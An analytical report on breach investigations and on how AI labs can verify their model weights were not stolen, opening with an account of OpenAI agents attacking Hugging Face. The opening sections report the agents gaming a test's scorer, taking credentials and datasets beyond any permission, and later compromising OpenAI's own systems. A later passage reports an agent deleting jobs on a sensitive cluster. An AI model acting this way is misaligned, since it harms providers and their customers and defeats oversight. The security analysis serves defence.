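| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents' activity, as Hugging Face later reconstructed it |
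| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and the outside researchers publish theirs |

Hugging Face first notified users three days after the activity ended. Microsoft took 25 days after the State Department's warning to post publicly about Storm-0558. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact anyone affected "as required". It advised users to replace their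 access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement, though Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) lists when the FBI heard about it as an open question.

In that notice, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with "public, user-facing models", but this did not cover private models or copying. A lab worried mainly about theft of unreleased weights from a private repository had to wait for the later timeline or ask Hugging Face. One reader asked in the comments under the notice whether there was a feed that would tell users about future incidents.

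Hugging Face was much more specific by late July. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the test the agents were taking. It also reported that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. If that is right, the agents reached no private models, but the summary doesn't say so directly. The summary is based on about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover", partly from its own logs and partly from logs the agents had left on a machine elsewhere.

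Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, besides the five datasets, Hugging Face reported access to an internal database, service credentials, production systems and a small number of its source code repositories. Stolen credentials matter to a lab because some might give access to other customers' files, whether or not anyone used them that way.

Hugging Face corrected its timeline two days after publishing it, whereas Microsoft took 188 days to correct its crash dump explanation. Modal Labs, which rents out computing, had told Reuters that OpenAI's agent accessed its systems. Hugging Face's correction made clear that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised and that the weak point was one Modal customer's own setup. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face made the change quietly, so someone who had read the first version might not know about it.

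OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) promised to notify their owners directly.

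### What the outside researchers could see

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the two groups' findings.

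The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts at first. After the researchers noted the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set, which they estimate covered just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board.

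The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. Because there was so much to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

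OpenAI set the dates the researchers could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, when the private version had more than 100. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes.

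### How this compares with a public board

The researchers did some of what a good public board would do. They explained their methods and limits in detail, and they corrected the companies' account of the motive. They found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The researchers published 37 days after OpenAI discovered its role, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board published almost nine months after Microsoft first disclosed Storm-0558. They probably also saw more raw evidence on their narrow subject than the Board got from Microsoft.

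The researchers did not cover the extent of the security compromise, which Hugging Face's customers most needed to know. OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation were also outside their scope. Nor could they examine the days after 13 July, when the agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI hosts data and fine-tuned models for other businesses, and those businesses have only OpenAI's account of that part of the incident.

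No outside group appears to have published a review of Hugging Face's side either. The company hired forensic specialists, but its users know only what it chose to publish about the results. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found Hugging Face's account noticeably more technical than OpenAI's, which left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

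The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't compel evidence, but it chose its own questions and publicly criticised Microsoft, whose cooperation it depended on. It also took evidence from victims and other companies, so it could compare Microsoft's account with theirs. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted NTSB-level access, required by law if companies wouldn't agree to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the right to run the models involved and study their training data. Such investigations would address why an AI system misbehaved, but they wouldn't necessarily establish whether somebody had opened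 a lab's storage.

The Hugging Face case was also unusually easy to investigate from outside, because the company behind the intruder came forward and shared its records. A foreign intelligence service that copied a lab's weights would not do this, so investigators would have only the provider's logs and whatever records the lab had kept.

Until a public board exists, a lab could ask for a private version in its hosting contract. The lab and the provider would agree on an investigator before any breach. The contract would include the lab's files in the investigation and require the provider to preserve its logs from the first suspicion of a breach. The lab would receive the full findings about its files, even if the provider kept the rest confidential.

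## Can an investigation prove that nothing was taken?

At the end of an investigation, a provider often tells customers that it found no evidence of access to their files. A customer can't judge this without knowing what the search could have found. Breach notices tend to blur three different statements:

| Statement | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of access" | Somebody looked and found nothing. This can be true even if the provider kept no logs. |
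| "Our logs would have shown access, and they show none" | The system recorded this kind of access throughout the intrusion, the provider still has the records unaltered, and the investigators looked for the right entries. |
| "Access was impossible" | The intruder had no route to the files, and the provider knows every route the intruder could have used. |

A provider can truthfully report that it found no evidence of theft even after a theft has occurred. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, yet Storm-0558 was signing login tokens with a key from that system.

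A provider can show that its logs would have revealed access by repeating what the intruder did and checking that an entry appears. CISA did this during the Storm-0558 investigation. It couldn't forge a token without the stolen key, but it copied the way the group had downloaded email and concluded that the group couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. The State Department had paid for that log, so it could treat a lack of suspicious entries for a mailbox as good evidence that the group hadn't read it. Victims without the log couldn't use CISA's finding to check whether their email had already been read.

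A claim that access was impossible has to rest on how the system works, whatever the logs contain. For example, the Board reports that Google, where it can, records the login tokens it issues in a database and uses those records to check that a token is genuine. A token forged with a stolen signing key would fail that check. Microsoft (2024) has set a goal of protecting all its identity tokens in a similar way. But such a check blocks only forged tokens, so the provider would still have to rule out stolen passwords, dishonest staff and unknown flaws.

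### How much a clean search should reassure a lab

Suppose a lab thinks, before anyone searches the logs, that there is a 30% chance that an intruder copied its weights. Call this chance p. Call d the chance that a search of the logs would reveal the theft if there was one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of theft becomes:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 300 of 1,000 labs in the same position lost their weights and d is 0.9, the search finds 270 of the thefts and misses 30. The 700 labs that lost nothing also get a clean result, so 30 of the 730 labs with a clean result are victims, or about 4%. If d is 0.5, 150 of the 850 labs with a clean result are victims, or about 18%. If d is 0.1, the figure is 270 of 970, or about 28%, which is barely below the 30% of all labs that lost their weights.

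The formula assumes that investigators never mistake innocent activity for a theft. For three starting estimates of the chance of theft, the table shows the updated chance after a search finds no sign of one.

| Chance that the logs would reveal a theft (d) | Starting estimate 5% | Starting estimate 30% | Starting estimate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 18% | 43% |
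| 0.1 | 5% | 28% | 57% |

The starting estimate is a judgement, and sensible people could disagree widely about it. It should be higher if the intruder held a credential that opened the lab's storage, and lower if the intruder only got into an unrelated system. The value of d is also partly a judgement, but it depends on facts the provider can supply, such as which logs it searched and how far back they went. The lab cannot estimate d from a notice that reports "no evidence" without those facts.

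### Logs that don't go back far enough

If an intruder had access for 180 days and the provider keeps logs for 30, the logs cover at most one sixth of the period. If the theft was equally likely on any day, the chance that a search would detect it (d) can't be higher than about 0.17, even if the logs record everything. A lab that put the chance of theft at 30% before the search would still put it at 26% after the search found nothing.

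The logs cover even less of the intrusion if the search starts after the intruder has left. In the earlier example, the intruder enters on 1 March and the lab hears about it on 8 May. If the provider removed the intruder on 10 April and the lab keeps its own logs for 30 days, they cover only 3 of the intruder's 41 days of access. If the notice came three days later, they would cover none of those days.

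A theft is probably more likely on some days of an intrusion than on others. An intruder who has to search for the weights would tend to copy them late in the intrusion, and logs from those days are more likely to survive. One who already knows where the weights are might copy them on the first day. The lab usually can't tell which kind of intruder it had.

Microsoft had a much longer period to cover when it investigated the theft of its signing key, because the group could have stolen the key at almost any time in the seven years before Microsoft disabled it. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses without finding out how the key was stolen. They included an insider taking the key while Microsoft was creating it and a quantum computer breaking the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it couldn't happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would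 now detect it.

Microsoft said it had no logs showing the theft because of its "log retention policies". Wiz called this understandable, because the activity might have stretched over two years. Limited retention is reasonable for ordinary logs, which are enormous, but harder to justify for records of who opened a key store. Those records should be much smaller, and they matter for as long as the key works.

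The same investigation was much better at finding which mailboxes the group had opened. Once Microsoft disabled the key, its systems stopped signing tokens with it, so any new token signed with that key came from the intruder. Microsoft could therefore identify the group's activity with high confidence wherever it still had logs. Because d can vary from high to near zero between questions in the same investigation, a lab should ask which question a reassurance covers.

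### Logs that nobody kept or that went missing

Keeping logs longer doesn't help if nobody collected them. After Storm-0558, Microsoft had no earlier mailbox records to give the Commerce Department. Some gaps like this still result from settings. Microsoft's guidance on the expanded logs calls records of what people search for in email and shared documents "critical" for tracing intruders, but Microsoft leaves this logging off by default. These records matter to a lab because an intruder might well start by searching for its passwords.

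Providers can also lose logs by accident. In September 2024, Microsoft's fix for a fault in its log collection service triggered a bug in some of the internal software that uploads log data, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. The bug took effect late on 2 September. Stewart reports in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* that logs were patchy until 19 September, and SC Media reports disruption into early October.

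The affected products included Entra (Microsoft's login service) and Sentinel (which companies use to watch for intruders). Microsoft said the failure was unrelated to a security compromise and that it had told all affected customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SC Media cites a report that at least two affected organisations hadn't been told.

If an intruder was active for the whole of September and a service lost all its logs from 3 to 19 September, the surviving logs would cover 13 days out of 30. A lab that initially put the chance of theft at 30% would lower it to about 20% after a search of those logs found nothing. But if the lab didn't know about the loss, it would think its logs covered the whole month. It could guard against this by having a program open a harmless test file every hour and checking that each access appears in the log.

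### Access that the customer can't see

Some access leaves the customer no record, even when every log is working. In July 2025 a researcher reported a flaw in Entra (CVE-2025-55241) that could have let an outsider into almost any customer's tenant. The researcher's account, *One Token to rule them all*, explains that an older interface didn't log individual requests, so an outsider could have read a company's list of users, security settings and application details without leaving a trace in that company's logs. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Tenant Takeover Bug* adds that changes did leave log entries, but these could appear to come from trusted Microsoft services.

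Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after the report and published the flaw's identifier on 4 September, seven weeks after the fix. It found no sign of abuse in its internal records. The researcher published a search that customers could run for suspicious changes, but customers could not tell from their own logs whether anyone had read their data.

For a customer worried that somebody had read its directory, d was therefore zero, and a clean search should not have changed its estimate of the chance that this had happened. That estimate could still be low. There is no public sign that anyone else had found the flaw, and an intruder who wanted more than the directory would usually have had to change something, which would have left a log entry. Most customers were probably safe, but they had to rely on Microsoft's records for any evidence that their directories had been read.

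### Logs that an intruder could alter

An intruder with enough control might delete log entries or switch off logging. This can damage an investigation far more than an accident that loses the same amount of data, because an intruder will first delete the entry that shows the theft, while a fault that destroys 1% of entries at random will probably leave that entry intact.

Microsoft says that only a small group of security staff can manage its internal audit logs, that nobody in the group has permanent administrator access, and that at least one of the two systems that store the logs records all changes to how logging works. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen account, but a customer can't check whether they worked in a particular break-in. The Board doesn't report that Storm-0558 altered any logs, though there were no logs of the key theft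 itself.

### Okta's first count

Investigators can also have the right logs and misread them. Okta, which provides login services to other companies, had an intruder in its customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder took files that customers had sent to support and used login tokens from some of those files to get into five customers' accounts.

Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and the security firm BeyondTrust on 2 October. Bradbury (2023) explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that Okta investigated for 14 days without spotting the intruder's downloads in its own logs. Opening a file from a support case creates one type of log entry, but the intruder had gone straight to the system's file list, which creates another. Okta's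 staff were searching only for the first type. They found the downloads after BeyondTrust gave them a network address that the intruder had used.

Okta then counted 134 affected customers, which KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports was under 1% of Okta's more than 18,000 customers. Okta also found that its logs were missing the intruder's last few hours. When it obtained the missing logs, it discovered more stolen files. According to Cyber Daily's *Okta reveals more details of October data breach* (2023), Okta told customers in October that if they hadn't heard from it, "there is no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets".

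That turned out to be wrong. In late November, Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report listing the names and email addresses of everyone who used that support system. During the first investigation, Okta's staff had recreated this report with filters on, which made their copy much shorter. They noticed the mistake when they saw that the file in the log was larger than their copy. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* describes this check in some detail.

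The extra data was not very sensitive, since for 99.6% of those people it included no contact details beyond a name and email address. But Okta reclassified nearly all of its customers from unaffected to affected, even though the intruder had done nothing new. An outside forensics firm later found no evidence of anything beyond what Okta had by then reported, and Okta made its report available to customers.

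Customers in Okta's most secure government environments got the firmest reassurance, because they used a separate support system that the intruder hadn't entered. Okta's assurance to them depended only on showing that the intruder had stayed out of that system, not on interpreting every download correctly.

### How long providers keep logs now

Microsoft's standard audit log now keeps entries for 180 days by default, which matches the six months that the Board proposed in Recommendation 10. However, Microsoft describes this log as covering Microsoft 365 services, such as email and shared documents. A lab that keeps weights in Azure storage would need other logs, and would have to check separately how long those are kept.

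Microsoft's internal records may not go back any further. In 2024, the company wrote that it kept most audit data for 90 days in one internal system and 180 days in another, with each service team setting the exact period. A customer that learns of a break-in seven months late may therefore find that its own logs and most of Microsoft's are gone.

Six months of logs are enough to cover the 180-day intrusion above if the search starts on the intrusion's last day. If the intrusion lasted two years, 180 days of perfect logs would cover only a quarter of it. A lab that initially put the chance that something was taken at 30% would still put it at 24% after searching those logs and finding nothing.

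The Board asked for far longer retention where a theft could expose every customer at once. Under Recommendation 5, providers would log all access to their identity systems and private keys, and analyse those logs continuously. They would keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. The Board suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

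For the key that Storm-0558 stole, this would have meant keeping logs from 2016 until at least mid-2025. A provider can shorten that period by replacing its keys more often. If it replaces a key every month, as the Board suggests, it needs to keep that key's logs for about 25 months. Monthly replacement also gives a thief only a month to use the key.

### The cost of keeping more

The US government recently decided that its agencies were storing too much log data. In 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, it had issued a memo requiring them to keep a wide range of logs. In August 2023, government auditors found that more than a dozen agencies hadn't met the most basic requirements, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*.

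In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 2021 memo with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). OMB criticized the "retention of vast quantities of logging data" without clear use, as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Agencies must now keep their logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to the FedScoop commentary *Logging has entered the AI era*.

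CISA issued the detailed guidance in August (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*), and agencies then had 90 days to submit plans. They have a further 320 days to reach the most advanced standard (MeriTalk, *White House Revamps Federal Cyber Logging Rules*), so the timetable runs well into 2027. None of this requires a cloud provider to keep logs for a private lab.

OMB puts more weight on monitoring systems in real time, which is partly justified because logs cover more of an intrusion when it is caught sooner. If logs go back 30 days, catching an intruder after 90 days instead of 180 doubles the share of the intrusion they cover, just as doubling retention would. But this works only if the monitoring catches the intruder. The spies most likely to steal model weights are also the most likely to stay hidden for a year or more, and old logs may be the only evidence left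 of what they did.

A ten-year archive of logs costs money to store, and somebody has to be able to search it. It is also a privacy risk and an attractive target for attackers, because logs contain names, network addresses and details of people's working habits. A lab could limit the expense and the risk by keeping all logs for six months and only the most important ones, such as records of access to keys and weights, for several years.

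Protecting logs from alteration can take comparatively few resources. A provider can use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code, and store each entry's code in the next entry. If someone changes or removes an entry, the codes no longer match. An intruder who controlled the whole system could recalculate every code, so the provider would regularly send the latest one to the customer. The customer couldn't read anyone else's records from that code, which avoids providers' confidentiality objection to audits.

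This method, called tamper-evident logging, can't recover deleted entries or reveal access that the system never recorded. But a lab that found a mismatch would know that somebody had changed the log, and it should then treat a search that finds no sign of theft as very weak evidence that nothing was taken.

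## Can a frontier lab verify that its weights were not reached?

A frontier lab can sometimes show that no complete copy of its weights left a data centre, because the files are so large. It's much harder to show that nobody inside the provider's systems read the files or copied them to another machine in the same building.

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a connection in bits per second gives the time needed to copy the weights.

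| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second, as on a fast link inside a data centre | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

A model takes twice as long to copy at two bytes per parameter as at one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that compression shortens the time.

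A lab can take advantage of these times by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary" outbound limits in May 2025, along with monitoring that can block a transfer if the traffic looks unusual. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its systems would struggle to copy the weights out before somebody noticed.

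Outbound limits also help detection by keeping ordinary traffic small. A thief who copies at 10 megabits a second sends out 108 gigabytes a day. If a site normally sends 50 terabytes a day, that adds about 0.2%, which nobody would notice. If it normally sends 200 gigabytes, traffic rises by more than half.

A limit on outgoing traffic alone doesn't stop a patient intruder. The intruder in the earlier example had access for 41 days, from 1 March to 10 April, which is long enough to send out 4.4 terabytes at 10 megabits a second. To keep the total below one terabyte, the lab would have to hold all outgoing traffic to less than 2.3 megabits a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 70,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,400 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. This would probably be enough for a site used only for training, but not for a public chatbot.

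*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes that a lab compress its model's answers so that it can set a lower limit on total traffic. This would help because ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. It also suggests that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user.

The paper points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. A reliable count of outgoing data is therefore useful evidence even if the attacker used a method nobody has thought of. If the count for the whole intrusion is 50 gigabytes, at most a twentieth of the one-terabyte file can have left in that form. The lab still couldn't rule out the theft of its source code or a much smaller model.

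An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in answers to users that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking the model's outputs for this and allowing a message to leave the server only if it matches an incoming request.

### Copies that stay inside the provider's network

Outbound limits fail if the intruder can take the weights without crossing the boundary the lab monitors. Cloud storage services can copy files from one customer's account to another without sending them through the customer's own machines. If an intruder orders such a copy, the lab's network records may show only a short command or nothing at all. The intruder can then download the files from the other account, at any speed, over a connection the lab doesn't monitor.

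Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists technical restrictions that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic enforces them with the cloud provider's own policy tools. The restrictions should work well against a thief with an engineer's password, but they may not stop an intruder in the provider's control plane, who could change the policy or use an internal tool that bypasses it.

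Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a much stricter arrangement in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft is named after Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's 2024 report, which aims to withstand the most capable state attackers. A lab would keep its most sensitive weights in an isolated area within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware at the boundary would cap outgoing data even if an intruder had taken over the software. Staff would carry larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. They concede that this arrangement might make training across several sites infeasible.

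Labs currently distribute their models widely. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If each cloud provider holds a copy of the weights, ruling out theft from one does not rule out theft from the other two. Each release also involves several legitimate transfers of a very large file, which could make an unauthorized one harder to spot.

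A lab may not have logs for every copy of its weights. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, has described copying each model into accounts that Amazon runs. The lab has no access to those accounts or their logs. This protects the privacy of Bedrock's users, but it also means the lab cannot check who has opened its weights there.

### The records a lab can collect

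A lab that rents its machines can usually collect four kinds of record about access to its weights. The provider's software generates nearly all of them.

| Record | Who generates it | What it can show | How an intruder inside the provider might avoid or falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage access log | The provider's storage service, if the lab switched it on | Who read which file, when, and from what address | Read the disks or a backup directly, use a forged identity, or alter the log |
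| Key-use log | The provider's key service, or the lab if it holds the keys | Each request to unlock a file | Reuse a key that is already in memory, or copy weights that a machine has already unlocked |
| Network flow records | The provider's virtual network, or the lab's own equipment in a building it controls | Which machines exchanged data, when, and how much | Copy the files by a route the records don't cover |
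| Record of access by the provider's staff | The provider | Which employee action touched the lab's data, and why | Use a tool or emergency route outside the system, or give a false reason |

The storage service writes a log entry when it answers a request for a file. An intruder who reads the underlying disk makes no such request, so no entry appears. Encryption helps because the copied data may be unreadable without a key.

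Cloud providers commonly encrypt each file with its own data key and lock that data key with a master key. When someone opens the file, the storage service sends the key service a request to unlock the data key, and the key service logs it. Some optional features, such as AWS's S3 Bucket Keys, save the customer money by letting one request cover many files for a while. A lab that wants the log to show access to individual files should leave such features off.

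Flow records show which parties exchanged data and how much, but not the content. They are much more convincing if the lab collects them with its own equipment on the cables leaving a building it controls, because the provider's administrators then can't edit them.

A lab can also plant decoys. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included fake model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone opened them (Anthropic, 2026). An intruder inside the provider might well open one, since only the lab knows which files are real. But the alarm works only if the intruder's method of access creates a log entry, so a decoy doesn't help against someone copying a whole disk.

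If a single administrator account at the provider can alter all four records, they are not independent evidence, because someone who stole that account's password could have made them all look clean. The lab can reduce this problem by sending its logs to another company as they arrive, which protects old entries from later changes.

The lab's own monitoring may also have gaps. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of that report, describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who started it, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If someone had read a file instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert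 staff.

### What providers record about their own staff

Google sells Access Transparency, which gives customers a log of actions Google's staff take on their content. Each entry includes the action, the employee's rough location, and the reason, such as a support case. A related feature, Access Approval, lets the customer refuse a request for access. Google leaves some access out of the log, including access it is legally barred from disclosing and some work by its automated systems.

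Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject requests from support engineers who need to see their data on Azure, and it logs each decision. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies outside its normal procedures, such as a major outage, and for engineers who come across customer data by accident while fixing the platform.

Amazon relies mostly on the design of its machines to keep its staff from reading customers' content. It promises that AWS staff have no technical means of doing so on its current generation of virtual machines, which run on hardware it calls Nitro. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design in 2023 and supported the claim. If the claim is right, the design is better than a log of staff access, because there is no access to record. But the promise covers the rented machines and not every storage service, and a design review can't establish that a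 particular machine was working as designed at a particular time.

These features deal well with a curious or careless employee who uses the official tools. They are weaker evidence about an intruder, who would look for a route the tools don't cover. If a lab had switched on Access Transparency before an intrusion, an empty log would rule out only some ways of reading the weights. An entry in the log could be more useful. For example, one that cited a support case the lab never opened would be a strong reason to call the provider.

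### Keys held outside the provider

AWS and Google both support external key management for many of their services. If a lab uses it for its master keys, the provider has to send a request to an outside system each time it unlocks a data key. The lab gets a log of these requests that no one at the provider can edit, and it can cut off access by refusing further requests.

The lab can compare the number of key requests in such a log with the number it expects. Suppose the lab splits its weights into 1,000 files, each with its own data key, and loads the model 40 times during an intrusion. If the provider's systems never reuse a key, the log should show 40,000 requests. If it shows 41,000, somebody may have opened a complete extra copy. If it shows exactly 40,000, a thief who took the encrypted files from a disk probably can't read them.

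The reassurance applies only to the stored files. A popular model runs around the clock, so readable weights are always in some machine's memory. An intruder who can copy that memory can take the weights without another key request. Google can attach a reason to each request it sends to an outside key manager, but Google's systems generate that reason, and an intruder with deep enough access to them might supply a plausible one.

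Keeping encryption keys outside the cloud provider's control can also cause outages. If the lab's key system fails, its machines may be unable to load the model, and the lab is responsible rather than the provider.

### What attestation can establish

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a machine is using it. The chip keeps a program and its data in an area that the machine's own administrator can't read. With remote attestation, a distant lab can check that this protection is in place before it sends the key to its weights:

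1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short code, or hash, from the software and settings it has loaded.
3. The lab sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old result.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hash with its secret key.
5. The lab checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against its list of approved software.
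6. If both match, the lab releases the key to that machine.

As a result, the lab keeps its own list of every machine that has been able to unlock the weights. If all of them passed the check, the lab has good evidence that an administrator with an ordinary login to those machines couldn't read the weights. That evidence doesn't depend on the provider's logs. Of the methods available to a lab that rents its machines, this comes closest to showing that access was impossible.

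A valid attestation still leaves several ways in. It identifies the software the machine loaded, but an intruder may later exploit a flaw in that software. Thiergart and colleagues also describe "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines several approved operations to get data out. They write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

The hardware can have weaknesses too. On Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, data is encrypted on its way to the chip but not in the chip's own memory, which Nvidia protects by blocking access. On the newer Blackwell generation, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection and code checks depend on a secure area in the server's main processor. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose weights on an Nvidia chip.

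Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a company called Synkhronix demonstrated such a problem in October 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. Using a device that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted data between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys used for attestation. They could then make an unprotected machine appear to pass Nvidia's check. The attack requires physical access, which some of a provider's staff have but a hacker in another country generally doesn't. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

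Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's signing keys, since anyone who stole them might be able to certify a fake chip. With Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre, the manufacturer is at least a different company from the host. But Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon design, and there the lab could end up relying on the same company to host its weights and to certify the chips they run on.

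There's little public evidence that frontier labs rely on attestation to protect their largest models from their hosts in 2026. OpenAI called for chips that support attestation in 2024, and Anthropic published design principles for confidential inference (running a model under such protection) with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025. Neither publication shows that the company has deployed attestation widely. Attestation isn't among the ten security controls in Anthropic's February report, though that list is only a selection. Thiergart and colleagues see gaps in every commercial AI chip and advise labs to press manufacturers now, because new security features take years to develop.

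Anthropic wrote in the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it plans to deploy "inference systems in isolated environments in the near future". It has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. The prototype could reveal that somebody has swapped or altered a model, but it doesn't show that nobody has copied the weights.

### Recognising a stolen copy

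A lab that can't find traces of the copying might still recognise the copy. A fingerprint is a test that identifies a model from its behaviour or its weights, and a watermark is a pattern the lab adds deliberately. For example, the lab could train its model to give odd answers to 20 secret questions. If it later suspects that another company is running a stolen copy, it can ask that company's service those questions.

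Suppose an unrelated model would give each odd answer one time in 1,000. If the answers are independent, the chance of five or more matches out of 20 is less than one in 50 billion. Five matches would therefore give the lab very strong evidence of a link between the two models.

Shared odd behaviour might not mean the weights were stolen. A model trained on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, might pick up some of the same behaviour. A thief can also retrain a stolen model to remove these marks. If the lab also has the suspect model's weights, it can compare them directly with its own, which should distinguish a copy from an imitation more reliably.

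A lab could also learn which provider a leak came from by putting a different watermark in each provider's copy of the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies forensic watermarks, among other defences.

Fingerprints can identify a stolen model only if the lab can test the copy, for instance because someone has published it or sells access to it. The lab can't test a copy that an intelligence service runs privately on its own machines. Failing to find a copy is therefore almost no evidence that the kind of thief a frontier lab most fears hasn't taken the weights.

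### Three intrusions compared

Suppose a lab records every read of its weight files, stores those logs with another company, and keeps its master keys outside the provider, but doesn't use attestation. The table shows what the lab could learn after three different intrusions.

| Intrusion | What the lab could establish alone | What only the provider could establish | What neither might be able to establish |
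|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen lab credential | Which weight files the thief opened, when, and from what address | Whether the same thief tried other customers, and whether the lab's log is complete | What happened to the copy, and sometimes how the thief got the credential |
| Misused provider administrator account | Unexpected key requests, or odd entries in the record of staff access | Which internal tools and host machines the account used | Whether the account read memory on a machine that doesn't record this |
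| Forged control-plane token | Reads under a valid-looking identity that don't match a real login | Whether its systems issued the token, and where else somebody used the same signing key | How the signing key got out, and what happened before the oldest surviving logs |

In the stolen-credential case, the lab has a fair chance of getting a definite answer. If the weights are stored in 1,000 files and the thief opened only 600, the thief didn't get a complete copy by that route. If the credential couldn't open the weights at all, the lab can rule out that route much sooner.

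In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an API key, a credential for sending questions to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access for several weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic reported that nobody had taken weights, which is plausible because an API key lets its holder use a model without downloading it. But Anthropic needed the tip to discover that someone was using the key.

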